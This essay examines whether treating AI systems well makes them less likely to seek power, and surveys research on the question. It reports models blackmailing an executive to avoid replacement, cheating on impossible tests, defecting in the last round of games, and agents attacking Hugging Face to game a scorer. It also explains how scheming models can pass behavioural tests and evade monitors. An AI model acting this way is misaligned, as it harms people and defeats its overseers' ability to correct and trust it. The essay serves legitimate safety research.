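Redwood Research suggests two reasons why evidence of good treatment might make an AI less likely to seek power. The AI might expect to do reasonably well if people stay in control, which makes a takeover less attractive. Or it might be less motivated to disempower people who were "stretching out a cooperative hand". The prospect of good treatment would stop restraining an AI once a takeover was likely enough to succeed, but reluctance to turn on people who had treated it fairly might restrain it whatever its odds.

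### Where loyalty could come from

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute human honor to natural selection and doubt that training would reproduce it. But language models might acquire it from the human-written text they learn from. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) explains that a model first learns to predict this text, which requires it to represent how people feel and what they do as a result. Developers then train it to play a character, the AI assistant. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people.

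Human writing is full of people who repay kindness and resent betrayal. A model that plays a humanlike character might do both without anyone planning it. That would support treating AIs well, but it would also mean that treating them badly could create a grievance.

Good treatment would usually have to change a model's motives through training. A model's weights do not change while it works, so kindness in one conversation does not carry over to the next unless the developer saves it in some form. But developers may train new models on records of earlier conversations and on published accounts of how companies treat their AIs. Transformer reports that Anthropic partly blames its models' misbehavior on dystopian science fiction in their training data. If fiction can affect a model's behavior, true accounts of how a company treated its previous models might too.

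*Understand, align, cooperate*, an online essay on AI welfare and AI safety, argues that many of the best measures for protecting AI systems would also protect people. It acknowledges tensions between the two aims, but warns that people who think only about the tensions may overlook measures that serve both. Good treatment would be an especially valuable example of such a measure if it made an AI loyal.

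Good treatment during training is still a form of training, though, and can go wrong in the same ways as any other. The AI that gathered apples learned to collect shields even though its reward was correctly specified. A developer who rewards a model for expressing trust in people might get a model that trusts people, or one that has only learned to say it does.

### How much loyalty would be enough

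Loyalty can be added to the choice rule. Let L be how much the AI dislikes turning on people, measured as a share of the value it places on everything it could seize. The AI cooperates as long as

p < q × A / B + L

The table gives the smallest L that keeps the AI cooperating when it is 90 percent confident that people will keep their side of a deal.

| Odds of winning (p) | Loyalty needed if the offer is worth a fifth of everything | Loyalty needed if the offer is worth 99 percent of everything |
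|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | None |
| 95% | 77% | 6% |
| 99% | 81% | 10% |

If a modest payment nearly satisfies an AI, a little loyalty could keep it cooperating even when it thinks it is more likely to win by defecting than to be paid. To cooperate in the same situation, an AI that wants as much as it can get would have to dislike betrayal almost as much as it wanted everything else in the world. Risk aversion and loyalty therefore work much better together than separately.

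A grievance would make L negative. With the smaller offer, an AI without loyalty or grievance attacks when its odds of winning pass 18 percent. If it wanted revenge so much that attacking was worth an extra 10 percent of everything to it, it would attack when those odds passed 8 percent. Mistreatment could therefore hasten a conflict that good treatment would only have delayed.

### Why good behavior proves so little

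Watching a well-treated AI is a poor test of its loyalty, because a weak AI that is waiting for a chance to defect will also behave well. The more often such an AI slips, the better the test.

Suppose a company thinks there is an 80 percent chance its model is loyal. A loyal model would pass 99 percent of the company's tests, and a scheming one would pass 97 percent, because it occasionally gives itself away. If the model passes one test, the company should raise its estimate only to 80.3 percent. A failure is much more informative and should lower the estimate to 57 percent.

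If the same model passes a hundred separate tests, the estimate rises to about 97 percent. But if the schemer were as good at passing as the loyal model, the estimate would stay at 80 percent after any number of tests. The value of a clean record depends on how often schemers fail the tests. Nobody knows that rate, and it should decrease as models become more capable.

If a model behaves worse when researchers threaten it, it probably responds to its situation and isn't hiding much, because a careful schemer wouldn't have reacted so openly. Such a result is useful evidence about today's models, but weaker evidence about a later AI that plans ahead and hides its reactions.

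### What threats do to a model

Anthropic has tested its models in a scenario where they face an explicit threat of replacement. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. It can then try to save itself by blackmailing him.

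Sofroniew and colleagues used this scenario to study the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which characters felt that emotion. They recorded the model's activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gave them a pattern associated with each emotion, such as desperation. The patterns also appeared outside the stories. When a user reported taking larger and larger doses of a painkiller, the fear pattern grew stronger and the calm pattern weaker.

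The researchers could then steer the model with these patterns, as Zhang and colleagues did in their work on risk. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that an early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. Adding the pattern for desperation raised the rate, and adding the pattern for calm lowered it. The desperation pattern also rose without steering, as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

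Some of the other results resemble what a person might do. With moderate added anger, the model blackmailed more often. With a lot of added anger, it told the whole company about the affair, losing its leverage. But reducing nervousness also led to more blackmail, as if the model had lost its hesitation. Making an AI feel safer may therefore not make it behave better.

The effect also appeared without threats. In another test, the researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, such as summing a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The pattern for desperation grew with each failed attempt and peaked as the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the problem. The model cheated more when the researchers added desperation and less when they added calm. With added desperation, its written reasoning sometimes stayed composed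 while it cheated, so someone reading it might have noticed nothing wrong.

These experiments are good evidence that a state resembling desperation can cause misconduct in this model. They are weaker evidence about treatment, because the researchers changed the model's internal activity rather than how the company treated it. The researchers did not report, for example, whether Alex would blackmail less often if the company promised to keep it in storage or gave it a way to object. In a test of Claude 3 Opus that Transformer describes, the chance to raise an objection with an Anthropic staff member changed the model's behavior about as much as a donation to causes it chose.

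Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the emotion patterns mostly track whatever feeling is relevant to the next few words. They found no steady activity that amounted to a lasting mood, which counts against the idea that treatment works by creating one. A model can still look back over a conversation and work out that someone has insulted it, and training may have more lasting effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5's later training, for instance, strengthened the patterns for "gloomy" and "reflective" and weakened those for "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". So if treatment creates a lasting grudge or loyalty, it probably does so through training.

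Anthropic warns that training a model not to show emotion might teach it to hide the underlying state, and that this habit could spread into other kinds of deception. Punishing a model for complaining could therefore make its discontent harder to detect without reducing it. Anthropic suggests monitoring the model's internal patterns for early warnings instead. That could catch a model about to act out of panic, but it might miss a patient schemer that was calm.

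### Misconduct without a threat

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports an experiment in which models behaved about as badly without threats as with them, which suggests that threats were not the main cause of their harmful conduct. The researchers tested ten model variants in simulated scenarios, some about self-preservation and others about loyalty. Overall, the variants misbehaved in 73 percent of self-preservation cases and 75 percent of loyalty cases. Rates for individual variants ranged from 22 to 98 percent, and eight of the ten exceeded 65 percent.

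The scenarios differed more in how the models misbehaved. When their own survival was at stake, the models tended to break the rules directly, while in the loyalty scenarios they more often schemed to get around them. Many began with auxiliary steps, some of them harmless, and made their intentions clear only in the third to fifth turn, so an evaluator who stopped after two turns would have underestimated their misbehavior.

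Loyalty can itself lead to harm, since a model devoted to its employer might do wrong on the employer's behalf. People who want a loyal AI therefore have to say whom it should be loyal to. For a peaceful settlement, the AI would need some loyalty to people in general.

Little is known about the effect of everyday mistreatment, as opposed to staged threats. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched about 777,000 English conversations that users had with 25 models in 2023 for insults, threats, sexual pressure and attempts to force a model to ignore its rules. After correcting for false alarms, they estimated that 0.9 percent of users' messages, or roughly 13,500 of 1.5 million, mistreated the assistant. Most of the conversations came from a website where people compare chatbots, and those people probably behave differently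 from ordinary users.

Zeng and colleagues did not study how user hostility affected the models, but their results show why simply comparing models that received more and less of it would mislead. The share of conversations in which users harassed the model ranged from 0.5 percent for one model to 7.2 percent for another. Most of the difference was already present in users' opening messages. Some models, especially those with little safety training, attracted more hostile users. If the most abused models also behaved worst, the abuse need not have been the cause. Researchers would have to assign the treatment at random to find out.

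### Cooperation when the end is in sight

Repeated games bear more directly on whether good treatment only delays defection, because they can test whether a player still cooperates when doing so no longer helps its score. A player who cooperates in what it knows to be the last round either values something besides its own score or hasn't thought it through.

In the games reported in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played 7,668 ten-round sequences. Some models still cooperated more than half the time in the last round, when cooperating no longer benefits the player. People playing such games usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in that round. The models that kept cooperating mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning, which would fit a real preference for cooperating, but they may only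 have failed to reason backwards from the end. Other models built up trust and exploited it in the last round.

Other experiments found more widespread late defection. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation among groups of three agents collapsed in the last rounds of a ten-round game, and the agents moved together towards similar selfish choices. Telling agents to be selfish worked more reliably than telling them to be cooperative. Agents told to be selfish settled almost at once into the same behavior, while some of those told to be cooperative kept contributing and others defected, even late in the game.

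Hiding when a game will end makes a large difference to cooperation. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without being told that it always lasted 15 rounds. They cooperated 89 to 95 percent of the time throughout. The paper's first version compared this with what a player who knew the end would do, but a correction withdrew the comparison. Even a selfish player can have reason to cooperate when the end is unknown, so the high rate provides little evidence about motives.

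One experiment tested how an agent responds to being treated badly. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each choose a quantity, and each one's profit falls as the other's quantity rises. With x₁ and x₂ as the two quantities, the published figures imply a profit for the first agent of

x₁ × (15 − x₁ − x₂)

The two agents earn the most combined profit when each chooses 3.75, which gives each about 28. An agent that cheats by choosing 5.625 earns about 32 and leaves its partner with 21. In round 6, the researchers made the second agent choose 5.625. The first agent answered with 5.0, although about 4.7 would have earned it slightly more. If the second agent's profit follows the same formula, the first gave up about 0.1 in profit to reduce the second's by about 1.8. In round 7, the researchers had the second agent make amends by choosing only 2.5, and the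 first went back to 3.75.

Up to this point the agent's behavior looks like reciprocity, including paying a little to punish a cheat. But the game had a known end. The agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9 and to 5.25 in the last round, the choice that would earn it the most. It had restored good relations in round 7 but abandoned them when it no longer had a reason to maintain them. This is close to what skeptics expect of a misaligned AI, on a very small scale.

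These games vary how long the players will deal with each other, whereas the dispute about good treatment concerns what happens when one side becomes much stronger. A known end to the game and a shift in power both remove the threat of punishment, but a stronger player can also take what the other has. The other player in these games was also usually another program, and the stakes were points. A model that shares fairly when a few points are at stake might not do so when it could have everything, just as caution over small gambles may not carry over to large ones.

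### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents did serious harm outside a simulation. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research study the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

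The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and sorted the reasons the agents gave. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the tasks, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
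| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents, or returning a favor | 21 |

About 60 percent of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring, and about 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or records. No category covers resentment of OpenAI, fear of deletion or a wish for freedom. The agents seem to have wanted to pass. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received one of those tasks. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

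This is the strongest evidence so far that models can do serious damage without having been mistreated in any ordinary sense. The agents wanted a passing grade, so protecting them from deletion or promising them a fund would not have addressed their motive. Like the Claude model that cheated when it could not add up its list in time, they faced a demand they couldn't meet honestly. Letting them report a task as broken without penalty might have helped, because they would have had less reason to look for another way to pass. A passing grade would also have been easy to give, so it is a good example of the modest goals that Redwood Research thinks developers should consider satisfying. But a developer can't give out grades freely if the test is meant to show what the agents can do.

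The agents were also loyal, but to one another. Many shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. Some risked failing so that others could learn something, and explained this as altruism or as what the collective expected of them. Agents seldom traded favors explicitly, and METR noticed none free-riding on the others' work. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some settings, which may explain their loyalty. If so, training gave them a sense of common interest that led them to help with an attack many of them recognized as wrong.

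The agents showed much less concern for the people affected. They sometimes questioned the ethics of what they were doing, and one refused to join. When one agent asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to data, another vetoed the plan as manipulation. But these objections rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

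METR's findings on motive are provisional because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the sorting, and the investigators did not have time to check it closely. The same model accounted for about 5 percent of the agents under study, and METR found that it tended to accept the agents' own view of events. The investigators saw the reasoning the agents wrote down, which may not include everything that influenced them, so the table would omit any grievance that no agent put into words.

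The investigation also had no comparison group. Every agent received much the same instructions, so its findings can't show whether agents that OpenAI had treated differently would have behaved better. It also did not cover how the behavior arose in training. In July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called for investigations of serious incidents to examine what motives were behind the misconduct and how training and deployment had produced them.

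### What the experiments leave open

None of these studies observed the disputed choice, which is whether an AI that people have treated well would defeat them once it could. Today's models aren't powerful enough to face that choice. The Hugging Face agents came closest to a real opportunity because they broke into real systems, but they were trying to pass a test, and people could still shut them down.

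A model may also suspect that a scenario is invented, and it has some reason to if it finds both a plan to replace it and evidence of an affair it could use as leverage in the same inbox. A scheming model that suspected it was being tested would behave well, so the test would make it look safer than it is. A model might instead act out a familiar story about a cornered machine, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. Researchers cannot correct for both errors without knowing which is larger.

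Experiments show that threats, impossible demands and another player's betrayal can change what current models do, at least for a while. Nobody has yet shown that good treatment gives a model a lasting motive to cooperate even when defecting would benefit it. In the games, some models cooperated through the last round, while others waited until then to cheat.

### An experiment that would come closer

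A better experiment would need a model whose goals the researchers already knew. They could give it a harmless goal that requires a lot of resources, much as Anthropic's researchers built a misaligned version of Claude. The goal might be to get as much computing time as possible for drawing fractals. Some Claude models are said to draw them anyway when they have computing time to spare.

The researchers would then train, say, twenty copies of the model and randomly assign them to two groups that would do the same work over a long period. With one group, the developers would keep their promises, answer objections and replace tasks that turned out to be impossible. With the other, they would break some promises and ignore complaints. The researchers would have to compare whole copies rather than single conversations, because a thousand conversations with one copy can show how it behaves but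 not whether the treatment or some accident of its training caused that behavior.

Each copy would later share a pool of computing time with people over many rounds. It could take its agreed share, which should be worth a fifth of the pool to it, or try to seize the whole pool. Its chance of success would rise from 5 to 95 percent, and it would lose everything if it failed. The researchers would record the odds at which it tried to seize the pool.

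Good treatment also makes a model more confident of being paid, which could look like loyalty. To rule this out, the researchers could put each copy's share under its control at the start of every round, so that neither group had to trust anyone to pay it. If treatment affects only what a model expects to gain, both groups should then try to seize the pool once their chance of success passes about 20 percent. If the well-treated copies waited until 60 percent, they would be valuing not betraying people at about 40 percent of the pool. If they never tried, even at 95 percent, that would be the first direct evidence of the loyalty that good treatment is supposed to produce.

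The result would still come from an experiment with a small prize and models that people could switch off, so a copy that cooperated at 95 percent might be waiting for a bigger opportunity. Larger pools and longer waits would test this only up to a point, because nobody can safely offer a model the kind of opportunity it might be waiting for.

The experiment also works only if the copies believe the opportunity is real and nobody is watching, so the researchers would probably have to deceive them, including the group whose good treatment consisted largely of people being honest with it. Compensating the copies afterwards, as Redwood Research proposes for AIs that people have misled, might repair some of the damage. But later models could read about the experiment in their training data and become harder to test in the same way.

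Redwood Research also suggests a test in which developers truthfully tell a model that it has some resources, such as computing time, and watch how it uses them. The test breaks no trust, and developers could run it today on many models, including copies they had treated differently. But the model would know that people were watching, and a schemer would use the resources for something that looked harmless.
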